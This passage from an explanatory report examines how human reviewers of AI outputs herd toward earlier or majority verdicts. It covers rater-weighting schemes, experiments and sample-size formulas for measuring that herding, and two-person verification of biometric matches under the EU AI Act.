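Here too, "consistency" meant matching the majority of the available raters. Venire can catch a reviewer whose decision is unusual, but not a mistake that the whole team makes. A proposal by Lu and colleagues has the same problem. It calls in an expert when a group is slow to agree, because slow agreement can be a sign that the AI is wrong. In the mixed groups with an 85%-accurate AI, the expert was called in only 13% of the time, and the share of AI errors corrected rose only from 19% to 31%. Often, too many people followed the AI immediately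 for disagreement to appear. An organisation should therefore also send a random sample of uncontroversial items to panels.

Venire hides colleagues' real votes but lets a moderator see a chart of their predicted votes before she decides. Koshy and colleagues warn that moderators could defer to these predictions and start an "AI information cascade". In a trial with six moderators, participants mostly said that the predictions affected whether they started a panel, not whether they removed a comment, though they could have been influenced without noticing. Some moderators also decided against a panel because the model agreed with them, so if both were wrong, the comment could miss the second review that might have caught the mistake. Having moderators record a private judgement before they see the chart would reduce the risk of deference, and convening panels on randomly chosen cases would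 reduce the risk that shared mistakes go unreviewed.

Panels also delay decisions. One moderator pointed out that a verdict after three days hardly matters, because by then nobody is reading the post. Another suggested using panels to reverse decisions later. A bank could release a payment it had blocked, but it often can't recover money it has already sent.

### Scoring reviewers without rewarding agreement

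Even when earlier decisions are hidden, reviewers face pressure to conform if their scores depend on agreeing with the majority, as they do on Community Notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose instead basing raters' influence on how stable their judgements are.

Their method has two stages. It first fits the platform's usual model and uses it to predict each rating. The difference between the actual and predicted rating is called the residual, *e*. The method then averages each rater's squared residuals and gives her the weight:

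weight = 1 / average of *e*²

Finally, it fits the model again using these weights. Suppose the model predicts that a rater with a minority viewpoint will rate a note at 0.1, and she rates it at 0. Her residual is −0.1, and if her other residuals are the same size, her weight is 100. A rater whose residuals are typically 0.5 in either direction gets a weight of 4. The minority rater keeps her influence even if most people disagree with her, because the model can predict her disagreement.

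Alimohammadi and colleagues tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024. Its predictions of the following week's ratings had an average error 5.73% smaller than the usual model's and a median error 27.99% smaller. They also prove that if everyone rates honestly, these weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness among methods of this type.

They leave open whether the new score would make people more honest. The method no longer penalises people for dissenting consistently, but someone who always gave the rating that the average person would give could be very easy to predict, and so receive a high weight. Stable judgements can also be wrong. Because the model needs many people to rate overlapping sets of items, it would be hard to use in a team where only two people see each alert.

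Organisations that review AI outputs can often do better by including items with known answers. If the bank scored analysts on those items, it would not penalise them for disagreeing with colleagues who were wrong. The bank would need to vary the test items and replace them regularly, or analysts might learn to recognise them.

### Measuring herding in a review queue

An organisation can run an experiment to find out whether its own display of earlier verdicts causes reviewers to copy them. Suppose a bank sends some payments to a second reviewer. The software shows her the first reviewer's verdict for a random half of the payments and hides it for the rest. The bank then compares how often she agrees with the first verdict in each group.

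If a reviewer agrees with the earlier verdict 70% of the time when it is hidden and 75% when it is visible, showing it has removed five of every 30 disagreements, or one in six. The estimate for recalls in English breast screening is about the same. The bank can use the same method to test the effect of showing similar cases. For every item, it records which cases the software would show, hides them at random, and compares how often reviewers agree with the majority verdict from those cases when they are shown and when they are hidden.

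A small trial can easily miss an effect of this size. The standard formula for the number of items needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agreement rates. The number 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

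| Rise in agreement | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% to 72% | about 8,100 |
| 70% to 75% | about 1,250 |
| 70% to 80% | about 290 |

The formula treats every decision as independent. If a few reviewers make most of the decisions, the bank needs more items than the formula gives. It should also randomise within each reviewer's queue, so that careful and careless reviewers contribute to both groups. Reviewers must not be able to look up the hidden verdicts elsewhere, such as in a team chat.

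To find out whether the display does harm, the bank needs items where it knows the AI was wrong and the first reviewer accepted the error. Suppose second reviewers miss 20% of these errors when the first verdict is hidden and 35% when it is visible. Detecting that difference takes about 135 such items in each group. If first reviewers miss only a fifth of planted errors, the bank would have to plant about 680 per group to get that many.

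It can get there faster by keeping a bank of errors that first reviewers missed and sending each one to several second reviewers, only some of whom see the first verdict. Results from those who don't see it also show how often two people make the same mistake because an item is hard. It should include correct AI outputs in the bank too, since a display that helps reviewers catch errors may also lead them to reject good advice. It must also remove planted errors before they affect a customer.

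### Two-person verification under the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require at least two people to verify a remote biometric match "separately" before an organisation acts on it. This would apply, for example, to software that compares faces on a camera feed with a watchlist.

The exception for police, migration, border and asylum work applies where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. It could remove the second check from some of the cases where a false match does the most damage, such as arrests.

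The article is unclear about whether "separately" means only that each person must carry out a check, or also that neither may know the other's answer. The FBI's 2004 definition of verification was unclear on the same point, and the FBI's second examiners knew the first examiner's conclusion.

Two people who never see each other's answers will still both know that the software has proposed a match. To reduce this shared influence, an organisation could mix in pairs of faces that the software did not match and have both people record their answers before they learn which pairs it matched. Article 14(5) does not require this.

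It also does not specify what should happen when one person refuses to confirm a match. If the organisation can simply ask someone else, as FBI supervisors could, the second check becomes much weaker. An organisation that wants the second check to work should therefore record every refusal and show it to whoever makes the final decision.
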